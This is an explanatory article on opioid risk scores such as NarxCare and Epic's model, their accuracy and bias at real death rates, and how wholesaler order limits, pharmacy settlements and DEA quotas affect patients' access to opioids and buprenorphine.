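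This patient isn't on a high dose. The record shows 1,640 MME in the last 60 days, or about 27 a day, and 7,364 over two years, or about 10 a day. A limit of 90 MME a day would not have flagged this patient. The score is high partly because the patient had 15 prescribers in a year, which is a good reason for a doctor to ask questions, and partly because even a modest daily dose ranks high in a database where most people have received very few opioids.

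Because the scores are percentiles, a patient's score can also rise when the patient has changed nothing. If other doctors in the state taper their patients, and Bamboo Health updates its reference tables to match, the score of a patient on a steady dose rises. The last pain specialist in a district moves up a ranking of prescribers in the same way.

### Why several illnesses look like misuse

The published weights show how a patient with several illnesses is scored. The table gives invented values for three people who take the same amount of opioids. The first gets them from one doctor. The second has cancer, arthritis and an anxiety disorder, and an oncologist, a surgeon, a rheumatologist and a psychiatrist each prescribe a controlled drug. The third visits several doctors without telling any of them about the others, and sells the tablets.

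| Input | Weight | One doctor | Several specialists | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 1 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Pharmacies | 1 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Opioid dose | 3 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Sedatives | 1 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Overlapping days | 2 | 12 | 57 | 57 |
| Weighted average | | 38 | 68 | 68 |

Bamboo Health acknowledges that different patterns can produce the same score and tells doctors to look at the prescriptions behind it. One of its examples is a man with back pain who saw 17 prescribers in a year and scored 671. The company notes that he may attend a clinic with a changing staff, or may have to rely on urgent care. But most PDMP records include no diagnosis, which limits what doctors can learn from the prescriptions.

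Buonora and colleagues cite a study in which 20% of the patients who met a standard definition of "doctor and pharmacy shopping" had cancer. Stefan Kertesz, a professor of medicine in Alabama, argued in WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) that sicker people use more doctors and pharmacies, so the scores push clinicians to abandon the patients with the most serious illnesses. The company behind Narx Scores told the magazine that its algorithm focuses on rapid changes and gives less weight to people with stable prescriptions. The calculation it later published gives less weight to older prescriptions but has no term for stability.

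### What the overdose score records, and what it is supposed to predict

The Overdose Risk Score also runs from 000 to 999. It comes from a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the odds of an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Bamboo Health trained the first version on just over 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who died of unintentional overdoses between 2013 and 2016, and about 500,000 patients of similar age and sex who did not.

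The model was trained to predict death, using nine inputs that only record what pharmacies dispensed. Four of them measure opioid dose, two measure sedative dose, two count prescribers and one counts pharmacies. The past year's total opioid dose, in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), carries the most weight, at 25–30%. The company lists several overdose risk factors that the model leaves out, including mental illness, addiction, lung disease and previous overdose. The model also has no information about street drugs.

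Starting buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction that lowers the risk of death, can raise a patient's score because the MME totals include it. Bamboo Health warns doctors about this. Among the people who died, 7% in the training data and 23% in a later sample had prescriptions for addiction medication.

The company now claims much less for the score. The *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) advertised predictive models that calculate a patient's risk of outcomes "including overdose and addiction", and Bamboo Health's *NarxCare* (2022) still listed "predictive risk scores". The company's current FAQ says the score does not predict whether a patient will die of an overdose, but compares the patient's prescriptions with those of people who did. A resemblance matters to a doctor only if it goes with a higher chance of dying, so the comparison is in effect still a prediction.

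### The company's accuracy figures at real death rates

Bamboo Health reports that the score's positive predictive value was 75% in the original data. In the same tests, the score flagged 57% of the people who died and 19% of those who did not. These figures are consistent only if about half the people in the test sample had died, since 57 / (57 + 19) = 75%. Overdose deaths are much rarer among the patients doctors see. In Pennsylvania, 3,737 of about 3.02 million people with records in the state's PDMP, or 0.12%, died of an overdose within six months, according to *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues, 2025).

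The table applies that rate to the company's original figures and to its later test, which used about 400 deaths in another state between 2017 and 2023.

| | Original data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| People who died whom the score flagged | 57% | 63% |
| Other people whom the score flagged | 19% | 59% |
| Reported positive predictive value | 75% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value if 0.12% die | 0.37% | 0.13% |

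On the original figures, about one flag in 270 would be right. On the later ones, about one in 760 would be, only slightly better than the one in 810 from picking names at random. Bamboo Health doesn't state the cutoff it used. High scores do carry some information, since scores of 500 or more in the later data were 3.5 times as common among people who died as among the others. But 91% of the people who died had scored below 500, and more than half had scored below 200.

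The company attributes the decline mainly to illegal opioids, which a PDMP doesn't record, and to the spread of addiction medication. It says its second version performs better, but the manual gives no figures for it. The current FAQ mentions ten inputs, so some doctors may already be using a different model.

### Outside tests

In the one published validation study, researchers interviewed 1,523 people who were collecting opioids at 19 Kroger pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. The researchers compared Narx Scores, not the Overdose Risk Score, with people's answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use, and did not check whether high scorers later overdosed. Bamboo Health advertises the result in *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022) and states that it did not fund the researchers.

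Buonora and colleagues report that the scores had a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 13% when compared with the questionnaire. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two measures agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.35. False positives were most common among people with worse pain and those who were widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work. The study supports the researchers' proposal to use the scores to decide whom to ask more questions.

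Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, tried to rebuild the Overdose Risk Score from its published inputs, using California's PDMP and a national insurance database. Their models had positive predictive values between 1% and 32%, far below the reported 75%. They suggested that Bamboo Health might use undisclosed inputs or data processing, but the high death rate in the company's test sample is a simpler explanation for the gap. Their models predicted addiction medication in one data set and opioid-related diagnoses in the other, which affected about 1% and 11% of patients, respectively. At those rates, the company's reported sensitivity of 57% and false positive rate of 19% would produce positive predictive values of about 3% and 27%. The rebuilt models may therefore be no worse than the original.

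### Patients refused because of a score

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault was waiting for a scan at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, before a hip replacement. She told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. According to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, she recalls him answering, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She had several painful conditions, had undergone a number of operations and had seen many doctors.

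WIRED describes a Michigan graduate student, Kathryn, who went to a hospital in 2020 with severe pain from endometriosis. On her fourth day, a staff member told her that her scores were high and that she would get no more opioids. Two weeks later her gynecologist ended her care by letter, citing a NarxCare report. Kathryn had only one other doctor, a psychiatrist, but vets had prescribed opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates for her two sick dogs, and pharmacies record such prescriptions under the owner's name. NarxCare's maker said that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score.

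Both accounts come from the patients, and nobody has counted how often this happens. In both, clinicians gave the score as the reason for a refusal, although Bamboo Health repeatedly says that its scores aid medical decisions and should not be the "sole justification" for refusing a drug. Doctors can easily comply with that instruction, because one who wants to refuse can nearly always name a second reason, such as a high dose. The company's defense also leaves out the pressure on doctors. Most states require prescribers to check the PDMP, and a doctor who ignores a high score may worry about how that will look if the patient dies.

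Patients have few remedies. They can't open NarxCare, but they can request their PDMP data and ask the state to correct errors. The company also suggests contacting the medical board. None of this would have helped Amirault, whose record may have been accurate.

### Oliva's critique and the question of bias

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, argues in *Dosing Discrimination* that overdose risk scores probably overstate the risk of women, racial minorities, poor and rural patients, and people with disabilities. Poor patients more often pay cash and rural patients travel farther, so a model that treats cash and distance as warning signs will rate them as riskier. She also objects that governments built prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) as police tools. She doubts that doctors rely on the scores freely, because the DEA can use the same data against them.

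Oliva's claims about the data are the weakest part of her argument. She lists criminal records, sexual trauma, payment method and distance among NarxCare's inputs. The company's 2019 product sheet gave her some grounds for this, since it mentioned medical claims, health records and criminal justice data as possible sources. But in 2021 the company told WIRED that although it had designed the score to accept outside data, no state had chosen to add any. None of Oliva's four examples is among the nine inputs in the 2023 manual, and the company now denies ever having used criminal or sexual assault histories.

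Her argument about the number of prescribers still holds, because the score does use that number. *Examining Bias in the Narxcare Score*, a 2024 conference study by Wang, Snell and colleagues, analyzed California's PDMP data from 2010 to 2022. Having three or more prescribers was more common in neighborhoods with more residents who were older, poorer, less educated or disabled, and in neighborhoods with more White, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Native residents. Overlapping prescriptions followed a similar pattern for age, income and disability, but were less common in Asian and Hispanic neighborhoods.

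These are differences between neighborhoods, and the team didn't calculate anyone's score. A difference in an input also isn't necessarily a bias, since disabled people may really overdose more often. To show bias, researchers would need to compare patients with the same score and find that, for example, disabled patients died less often than others. Only Bamboo Health, or a state that linked its scores to death records, could easily do that. The company says it leaves out race, ethnicity, insurance and payment method, but that doesn't rule out bias, because prescriber counts can vary with disability whether or not disability is an input.

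### The Food and Drug Administration's position

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted certain programs that support clinicians' decisions. To qualify, a program must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, among other conditions. According to Wang, Stofer and colleagues, software that gives a risk score for a disease or condition counts as a device under the agency's guidance, reissued in 2026. Buonora and colleagues read the 2022 version the same way and concluded that it seemed to cover NarxCare.

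The FDA has not approved NarxCare and doesn't appear to have required Bamboo Health to apply for approval. In 2023, the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the agency to take the Overdose Risk Score off the market as an unproven and misbranded device. Anson reports in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'* that the FDA rejected the petition on procedural grounds. The agency therefore has not ruled on whether the score is a device.

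Bamboo Health could argue that the exemption applies because doctors can see every prescription behind the score. But doctors can't recalculate the score from those prescriptions, because the company discloses only rough weights, and only for some of the nine inputs. The FAQ's statements that the score predicts nothing and gives no treatment directives would also help the company's case. If the agency treated the score as a device, Bamboo Health would probably have to produce the evidence outside researchers have been asking for, including proof that patients do better when their doctors see the score.

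### Epic's score: the full arithmetic

Epic, the company behind the MyChart patient portal, offers hospitals and clinics its own opioid risk score. Unlike NarxCare's, it uses the patient's medical record. In *External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) followed 704,764 primary care patients without a diagnosis of opioid use disorder in three health systems and checked who received that diagnosis or overdosed within a year.

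The table combines their figures with Anson's counts of flagged patients. The published abstract lists four more patients without an event than its total allows, so the table uses the numbers that add up.

| | Overdose or diagnosis within a year | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,922 | 702,099 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,402 | 704,764 |

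The measures of accuracy follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, the share of patients with an event whom the score flagged, is 185 / 2,362 = 7.8%.
- Specificity, the share of patients without an event whom it left alone, is 699,922 / 702,402 = 99.6%.
- Positive predictive value is 185 / 2,665 = 6.9%.

The score's false positive rate was only 0.35%, but 93% of the patients it flagged were flagged wrongly, about 13 for each one rightly flagged, because only one patient in 300 had an event. Anson's article gives a "false positive rate" of 92.2%, but that figure is the share of events the score missed (2,177 of 2,362).

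Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge the score. The score classified 99.3% of patients correctly, but flagging nobody would have been correct for 99.7% of them.

The score ranks patients well, with a c-statistic of 0.815. This means that a randomly chosen patient who had an event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who didn't about 82% of the time. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found pooled c-statistics between 0.62 and 0.79 for five of the company's other tools, including its warning system for sepsis. A flagged patient was about 20 times as likely to have an event as the average patient.

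Lowering Epic's cutoff would catch more events, but the number of people flagged would grow much faster than the number of correct flags. If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an assumption that closely reproduces the actual results, catching half of the events would require flagging about 73,000 people, and only 1.6% of those flags would be correct.

Some of the 2,480 false positives may have had an undiagnosed addiction, and others may have avoided an overdose because a doctor saw the flag and helped. However, the study had to leave out people already diagnosed with opioid use disorder, because that diagnosis is one of the outcomes. Hooker told the drug policy magazine Filter, in *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, that she thought this exclusion was the main problem with the model. According to the article, Epic designed the score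 to be right about only one flagged patient in ten, which Hooker considered too few for clinical use.

### An openly described model in Pennsylvania

Sivaraman and colleagues describe a model, developed by researchers working with the state of Pennsylvania, that uses PDMP data to predict fatal opioid overdose within six months. The researchers linked prescription records to death records, tested 222 possible inputs and kept 20. The model had a c-statistic of 0.861 and tracked death rates better than the measures Pennsylvania's PDMP already used, such as MME.

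The model is still limited by how rare these deaths are. If it flagged the 1% of patients with the highest scores, about 30,200 people, and all 3,737 deaths were among them, its positive predictive value would be 12%. In a later group of 2.24 million people with 879 deaths, it would be less than 4% under the same assumptions. These are the highest values any model could reach by flagging 1% of patients.

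The team averaged the scores by ZIP code and county on a map, rather than asking doctors to act on individual scores. It showed the map to 11 officials from three county health departments, who might use it to decide where to send services. The officials liked the map but doubted that prescription data still matched an epidemic now driven by fentanyl. Some also wanted to know why a region's risk score hadn't fallen when its most important inputs had improved. A model that finds patterns in past deaths can't be used to answer that, because it doesn't show the effect of changing an input.

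### When refusals raise the score

A high score can also change the records used to calculate a patient's later scores. If a doctor drops a patient because of a high score, the patient may get a week's supply from an emergency department, then another from an urgent care clinic, and fill them at two pharmacies. A PDMP records these prescriptions, though not visits that end in refusal, so the counts of prescribers and pharmacies rise, and the count of overlaps may too. In the earlier table, the patient with one doctor had an average of 38. Raising that patient's values for prescribers, pharmacies and overlaps to 80, 60 and 50 would increase the average to 60, even at the same dose.

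*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated a loop of this kind, using hospital records and a stand-in model. Simulated doctors prescribed according to the score, and patients with higher scores then made more hospital visits, which affected their later scores. Across 1,780 simulations under 168 combinations of settings, the gap between men's and women's risk scores grew on average from 0.25% to 2.86%.

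The choice of model explained about 97% of the variation in how much the gap grew, while the score at which doctors reacted had almost no effect. This suggests checking for feedback when a company chooses its model, before any doctor sees a score. The team assumed the feedback loop and did not observe it in patients, so the simulation shows how a small gap could widen, but not whether the gap in NarxCare's scores has widened.

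### Help and refusal

Whether a flag that is right 7% of the time is worth acting on depends on the response. Let *p* be the positive predictive value, *B* the benefit to a patient whom the score flags correctly and *H* the harm to one whom it flags wrongly. Acting on the flag does more good than harm if

*H* / *B* < *p* / (1 − *p*).

For Epic's score, the right-hand side is 185 / 2,480, or about 1/13. Offering naloxone passes easily, and so does a tactful conversation about sedatives. But the score missed 92% of events, so a clinic that offered naloxone only to flagged patients would have missed 2,177 people who later had an overdose or a diagnosis. It would do better to offer naloxone to everyone who takes opioids.

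A looser cutoff makes sense when responding to a flag takes little effort. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a randomized trial in the primary care practices of UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system, in which a model prompts clinicians about patients at raised risk of overdose. Its cutoff is the 92.5th percentile of predicted risk, whereas Epic's score flagged 0.4% of patients. The researchers first ran the model silently for four months to check its accuracy and fairness. The trial should show whether linking flags to help for patients improves care, which neither Bamboo Health nor Epic appears to have tested.

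Refusal would have to prevent a great deal of harm among the 185 to make up for pain and withdrawal among the 2,480, and it may not prevent any. In the British Columbia study, patients with an addiction diagnosis who weren't on addiction medication overdosed about three times as often after their prescriptions stopped. If refusal raises the risk for patients whom the score flags correctly, *B* is negative, and a more accurate score would do more harm.

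## Order limits and refused prescriptions at pharmacies

A patient can get a prescribed drug only if the pharmacy has it in stock, which depends on its wholesaler, and the pharmacist is willing to dispense it. Federal law requires both wholesalers and pharmacists to watch for diversion. For years many of them did this badly, and governments have since made them pay billions of dollars.

### Suspicious orders and red flags

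A wholesaler that sells controlled drugs must run a system to detect suspicious orders from pharmacies and must report those orders to the DEA. The legal definition covers orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern, but it sets no numerical thresholds. Varisco, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access*, explain that a 2018 law required the DEA to collect the reports in one central system but let each wholesaler decide what counts as suspicious.

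Pharmacists share legal responsibility for the prescriptions they fill, and they look for red flags, or signs that a prescription may not be genuine. Examples include a patient who asks for a refill too early, pays cash, lives far away, or wants an opioid, a benzodiazepine and a muscle relaxant together. A high NarxCare score can also raise suspicion. The pharmacist is supposed to resolve the red flag before dispensing, for example by calling the doctor, and to refuse if doubt remains. The DEA has set out the red flags mostly in its cases against particular pharmacies.

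### How wholesalers missed diversion

Wholesalers applied the definition of a suspicious order very differently. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *McCaskill Report Shows 1.6 Billion Opioid Doses Entered Missouri from 2012-2017*, McKesson and AmerisourceBergen each shipped about 650 million doses to Missouri in those six years, but McKesson reported 16,714 suspicious orders to the DEA and AmerisourceBergen reported 224.

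AmerisourceBergen told NPR that it investigated every order its algorithm flagged instead of reporting them all to the DEA, according to Becker's ASC's *McKesson, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health flooded Missouri with 1.6B opioid doses*. This was a reasonable way to spare the agency false alarms, since McKesson was sending it more than 50 reports a week about one state. But it also let the company earning money from an order decide whether the DEA heard about it. The number of orders either company flagged or reported doesn't show how much diversion it caught, because nobody knows how many of those orders were diverted.

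Many wholesalers also limited how much a pharmacy could buy, but these limits could fail at several points. *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored*, a congressional report on West Virginia, has case studies of whether H.D. Smith set limits at all, how accurately Cardinal Health set them and how it vetted requests to raise them, and how McKesson enforced them.

Even a well-enforced limit did little against a pharmacy that bought from several wholesalers. If each wholesaler will ship at most 13,000 tablets a month, a pharmacy can get 100,000 by buying from eight, and it will look like an ordinary customer to each of them. Attari, Helm and Mejia, researchers at Indiana University, studied this practice using the DEA's records of every opioid shipment from 2006 to 2014. They would expect a pharmacy to have one to three opioid wholesalers, but found some with 25, according to Medical Xpress' *Exploitation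 of supply chain monitoring loopholes fueled US opioid epidemic, study finds* (2024). A one-unit increase in their measures of supply complexity was associated with 16% more opioid dispensing.

A pharmacy might use many wholesalers for innocent reasons, such as price or an unreliable supplier, so the researchers looked for evidence that the extra pills went to misuse. They used the rollout of a version of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, redesigned to deter abuse. It reached pharmacies at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Dispensing fell about 15% more at pharmacies with complex supply than at the others. People with pain had little reason to leave one type of pharmacy faster than the other, so this is fairly good evidence that pharmacies with complex supply had been supplying more misuse.

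Wholesalers reported every shipment to the DEA, so the agency had the data to expose the split orders. But its 23 field divisions often worked independently, and a division that received a report about a pharmacy was unlikely to tell the others. For years, no one acted on the total in the federal database.

### What the wholesalers agreed to

Starting in about 2017, thousands of state and local governments sued companies in the opioid supply chain. In 2021 the three largest wholesalers, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), agreed to settle for up to $21 billion over 18 years. Their new monitoring duties began in 2022 and run until about April 2032, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025).

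*Injunctive Relief* (2022), which sets out the monitoring terms, fixes several of the old weaknesses. Sales staff can no longer set or adjust a pharmacy's limit, and can't earn commissions based on targets for controlled drugs. A wholesaler must block any order that exceeds a limit, as well as report it. The three companies must also pay for an independent clearinghouse that pools their shipment data, so a pharmacy can't hide its total by splitting orders among them.

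The terms also list nine red flags for wholesalers to check in a pharmacy's business. Some are better proxies than the raw volumes in earlier sections, because they compare a pharmacy with itself. For example, a wholesaler looks at the share of opioid patients who live far away, but takes into account how many of the pharmacy's other patients do. A rural pharmacy whose customers all drive 40 miles should therefore pass this check.

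Other red flags will catch many honest pharmacies. One applies if the five busiest prescribers of the most commonly diverted drugs write more than half of a pharmacy's prescriptions for them. This is always true in a town with five or fewer prescribers, and each time a doctor in a larger town stops prescribing opioids, the remaining prescribers account for a larger share. Another applies if a different wholesaler has already cut the pharmacy off over concerns about controlled drugs. This helps stop a dishonest owner from moving from supplier to supplier, but it can also lead one wholesaler to refuse a pharmacy because of another's mistake.

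Each wholesaler must also collect questionnaires every year from 500 pharmacies, half of which are its largest buyers of commonly diverted drugs. The other half represent different regions and types of pharmacy, so their answers could show how often an ordinary pharmacy has problems, which a list of top buyers can't show. The federal rankings of doctors had no such comparison.

### A pharmacy that takes on a closed clinic's patients

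The settlement lets wholesalers choose the formula for limits, but they must mainly use statistical models that take into account the pharmacy's size, its past orders or sales, the orders of pharmacies in similar areas and the diversion risk of each drug. They may also consider the pharmacy's type of business if they can verify it. They must not tell the pharmacy what its limit is or how they calculated it.

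Consider a hypothetical wholesaler that limits each pharmacy's monthly oxycodone orders to 30% above the average it shipped there over the past year. A pharmacy that has averaged 10,000 tablets a month can order up to 13,000. Then a nearby pain clinic closes. A doctor 60 miles away takes over 60 of its patients, each on four tablets a day, and they start filling their prescriptions at this pharmacy. They need 60 × 4 × 30 = 7,200 tablets a month, and they also fill prescriptions for other medicines there.

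| Monthly figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone tablets needed | 10,000 | 17,200 |
| Doses of non-controlled medicines | 300,000 | 310,800 |
| Oxycodone tablets per 100 other doses | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Share of oxycodone from the distant doctor | 0% | 42% |
| Order limit | 13,000 | 13,000 |

The pharmacist now orders 4,300 tablets a week. The first three orders arrive and bring the total to 12,900. The fourth would exceed the limit, so the wholesaler blocks all of it and reports it as suspicious. The pharmacy then lacks a month's supply for about 36 patients. They may include people who have used the pharmacy for years, since the shortage affects whoever needs a refill in the last week.

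Four of the settlement's red flags may now apply. The pharmacy's oxycodone orders have grown far faster than its other orders and make up a larger share of the total, a leading prescriber is more than 50 miles away, and the top five prescribers probably account for over half of the prescriptions. The pharmacy would look much the same if the clinic had been a pill mill whose customers had found a new doctor to sell them prescriptions. The wholesaler can get data on patients' ZIP codes, doses and payment methods, but not their diagnoses.

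If a pharmacist asks for a higher limit, the wholesaler must find out why, review three months of dispensing data and, if necessary, visit the pharmacy. A pharmacist who asks in the first week has three months of records that show no need for more. A wholesaler that grants the request must put its reasons in writing, but the section on limits does not require this for a refusal. The wholesaler also must not warn the pharmacy that it is nearing the limit or suggest that it apply for an increase.

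After a year of receiving 12,900 tablets a month, the pharmacy gets a new limit of 12,900 × 1.3 = 16,770. The fourth weekly order would still bring the total to 17,200, so the wholesaler blocks it again, and the average stays at 12,900 for another year. The pharmacist could get 3,870 more tablets each month by making the last order smaller, but would have to know the limit to do it.

The secrecy is meant to keep a dishonest owner from ordering just below the limit every month, as Goodhart's law would predict. But it also keeps an honest pharmacist from planning around the limit. A second wholesaler might fill the gap, but buying from several wholesalers is what the order splitters did, and it can attract scrutiny.

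### The cases against Walgreens and CVS

The large pharmacy chains made their own settlements with state and local governments. Walgreens and CVS each agreed to pay about $5 billion and Walmart about $3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until 2032 they must check prescriptions for red flags, and they may not penalize pharmacists for missing targets that depend on sales of controlled drugs.

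The federal government pursued separate cases. In April 2025 Walgreens agreed to pay $300 million, and another $50 million if the company was sold or merged before a set date, over allegations that it filled millions of invalid prescriptions between 2012 and 2023 (VA OIG's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350M*). Prosecutors alleged that its pharmacists filled opioid prescriptions too early and in excessive quantities and dispensed the three-drug combination, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walgreens agrees to pay at least $300 million in opioid settlement* (2025). The company allegedly pressed pharmacists to fill prescriptions quickly without checking they were legitimate.

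The Justice Department made public a similar complaint against CVS in December 2024. The complaint alleged that CVS understaffed its pharmacies and tied pay to performance metrics, so that pharmacists rushed through prescriptions, including some from known pill mills. CVS also allegedly kept its pharmacists from warning one another about particular prescribers, according to USPS OIG's *Justice Department Files Nationwide Lawsuit Alleging CVS Knowingly Dispensed Controlled Substances* (2024). If the allegations are right, CVS judged pharmacy work by speed and rewarded pharmacists for skipping the check that the law required.

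CVS settled for $315 million in October 2026 (Richer, 2026, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*). It admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to add safeguards. In 2024, it had complained that the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice". The complaint is self-serving but has some force, because the law gives pharmacists no list of red flags and no test for when one is resolved. But it is a poor defense if CVS filled prescriptions from a clinic it already knew was a pill mill.

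Pharmacies have won some cases. In May 2026 a Florida judge ended a suit in which hospitals sought to make Walmart, Walgreens and CVS cover the cost of treating opioid patients. After a jury deadlocked, the judge ruled that the hospitals could not sue over indirect harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Walmart, Walgreens, CVS Shed Florida Hospitals’ Opioid RICO Suit* (2026).

### What a mistake costs

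The settlements changed what a pharmacy stands to lose. A pharmacist who acts on a red flag faces the same trade-off as a doctor who acts on a risk score, but the pharmacy counts only its own money. If *G* is the profit it gives up by refusing a legitimate prescription, *L* the loss it avoids by refusing an illegitimate one, and *p* the positive predictive value of the red flag, refusing pays if

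*G* / *L* < *p* / (1 − *p*).

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy earns $5 on each flagged prescription it fills and expects to lose $5,000 in penalties and legal costs on each one that is illegitimate. It is then better off financially refusing all flagged prescriptions if more than about one in 1,000 is illegitimate. If two in 1,000 are, it turns away 998 patients with valid prescriptions.

The comparison leaves out the harm to those patients. A refused patient can complain to the state pharmacy board, but a complaint rarely has consequences for the pharmacy and is hard to pursue while in withdrawal. Before the lawsuits, chains erred toward filling too many prescriptions, because they earned money on each one and seldom lost any for filling a bad one.

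A wholesaler earns little from one pharmacy's opioid orders, while diversion at that pharmacy could lead to renewed action by regulators and 50 state attorneys general. Cutting off a flagged pharmacy is therefore safer for the wholesaler than keeping it. The settlement offers some protection to a wholesaler that keeps the pharmacy, because a documented, good-faith decision can't by itself support a later claim against it.

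### Limits on an addiction medicine

The clearest harm from the limits involves buprenorphine, an addiction treatment that is itself a mild opioid. Treatment with this kind of medicine cuts deaths among people with opioid addiction by more than half, according to Varisco and colleagues, and buprenorphine is involved in only about 2% of opioid overdose deaths, nearly always alongside another drug. Blocking an order of buprenorphine is therefore much more dangerous than letting a doubtful one through.

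The settlement treats buprenorphine inconsistently. The drug isn't on the settlement's list of highly diverted drugs, and under the terms, wholesalers are to consider access to addiction treatment before adding any drug to that list. But the red flag for unusual formulations classifies buprenorphine without naloxone as high-risk.

Varisco and colleagues held seven focus groups and four interviews with a total of 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia. Wholesalers came up in every session with little prompting. A chain pharmacist in West Virginia said that a wholesaler had cut off the store's controlled drugs without notice. Another described a store on the same corner as an addiction treatment center that reached its order limit two weeks before the period ended. Some pharmacists said they had waited four weeks or more before they could buy controlled drugs again. Even a treatment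 gap of two weeks or less raises a patient's risk of death.

Some pharmacists rationed before they reached any limit. One in Texas tried to restrict out-of-town prescriptions so that regular customers with cancer would get their medicine. One in California had concluded from the pharmacy's own reports that controlled drugs could make up no more than 20% of its prescriptions. Others said that exceeding the limit for one drug had stopped their orders of all opioids, although the settlement defines limits by drug or drug family. When a pharmacist guesses at a secret limit and turns patients away to stay below it, there is no blocked order for a regulator to count.

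These accounts show how limits can interrupt treatment but not how often they do, because the researchers chose participants to cover different kinds of area and nobody collects data on how many pharmacies reach their limits. The team also convened 22 experts, who recommended that wholesalers monitor buprenorphine separately from other drugs and urgently approve requests for more of it. The experts also agreed that wholesalers should explain their monitoring and give pharmacies written notice before cutting them off, but a later review panel dropped this proposal because the settlement made it infeasible.

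### Refusals counted and refusals reported

Researchers can measure part of the problem without relying on patients or pharmacists to come forward, by telephoning a sample of pharmacies and asking for buprenorphine, as two recent studies did. *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment* (Hendy, Hill and colleagues, 2025) reported that between 40% and 50% of the pharmacies had none available. *Rural community pharmacist willingness to dispense Suboxone®* (Trull, Major and colleagues, 2021) was a secret-shopper study, so the pharmacists didn't know that the caller was a researcher, and their answers were probably closer to what a patient would hear.

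Insurance claims give a lower figure. Freeman, Hammerslag and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to Buprenorphine Dispensing by Medicaid-Participating Community Retail Pharmacies*, found that 80.4% of pharmacies that dispensed opioids to Medicaid patients in 2019 also dispensed buprenorphine to them, while 19.6% did not. The results are compatible because a pharmacy that fills one buprenorphine prescription a year appears in the claims but may well have none in stock when someone calls.

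Neither method can show that order limits caused the shortage. Freeman and colleagues found that pharmacies dispensed buprenorphine about as commonly as varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking that is less stigmatized and much less regulated. If fear of the DEA and wholesalers' limits were the main obstacles, varenicline should have been much easier to find. Low demand, or the cost of keeping a slow-selling drug in stock, probably explains part of the shortage.

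Hendy and colleagues surveyed patients who were getting addiction treatment by telemedicine in five states. They invited 1,800 patients at random from clinic records, balanced between urban and rural areas, and only 601 answered. Nearly a third (192) said they had gone without buprenorphine in the past year because they couldn't get a prescription filled. Only 165 reported any problem filling one, so some of the answers must be inconsistent. Of those 165, 90 said the pharmacy had to order the drug, and 15 said it couldn't because of an order limit or a backorder. Order limits may therefore have directly stopped at most 15 of the 601 patients from getting the drug, though they may also be why some pharmacies kept so little in stock. Some of the researchers worked for Workit Health, a telemedicine company.

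There seems to be no comparable count for pain patients. Their accounts mostly come from advocacy sites and public comments. Pain News Network's *'Stop This Insanity'*, for example, quotes comments that patients and others sent to the DEA about opioid supplies. These accounts may all be true, but people with a bad experience are much more likely to write. If pharmacies refused 5% of pain patients, and those patients were 20 times as likely as others to comment, just over half of the comments would describe a refusal. A secret-shopper study of pain prescriptions would be harder to run, because the caller would need a real prescription for a controlled drug to learn whether the pharmacist would fill it.

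### National production quotas

The DEA also limits supply at the factory by capping how many kilograms of each Schedule II drug manufacturers may make each year and dividing the total among individual plants. The quotas target volume, as the Justice Department did when it aimed to cut opioid prescriptions by a third. They don't distinguish between a kilogram used for tablets at a pill mill and one used for injections in an operating room. Brookings' *Bound by quota* (2026) calls the quotas a crude tool because most diversion happens later, when doctors prescribe the drugs and pharmacies dispense them.

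The DEA bases the caps largely on past sales. When a cap already limits sales, the sales figures reflect the cap rather than what patients need, much as the pharmacy in the example could never raise its average above 12,900. If one factory breaks down, others can't make up the difference without more quota. Injectable morphine has been in shortage since 2017. In their analysis, Wosinska and Graham (2026) note that fentanyl and hydromorphone were on the shortage list too. Manufacturing problems and low profits also cause shortages of drugs that have no quota, so quotas can't explain all of these shortages.

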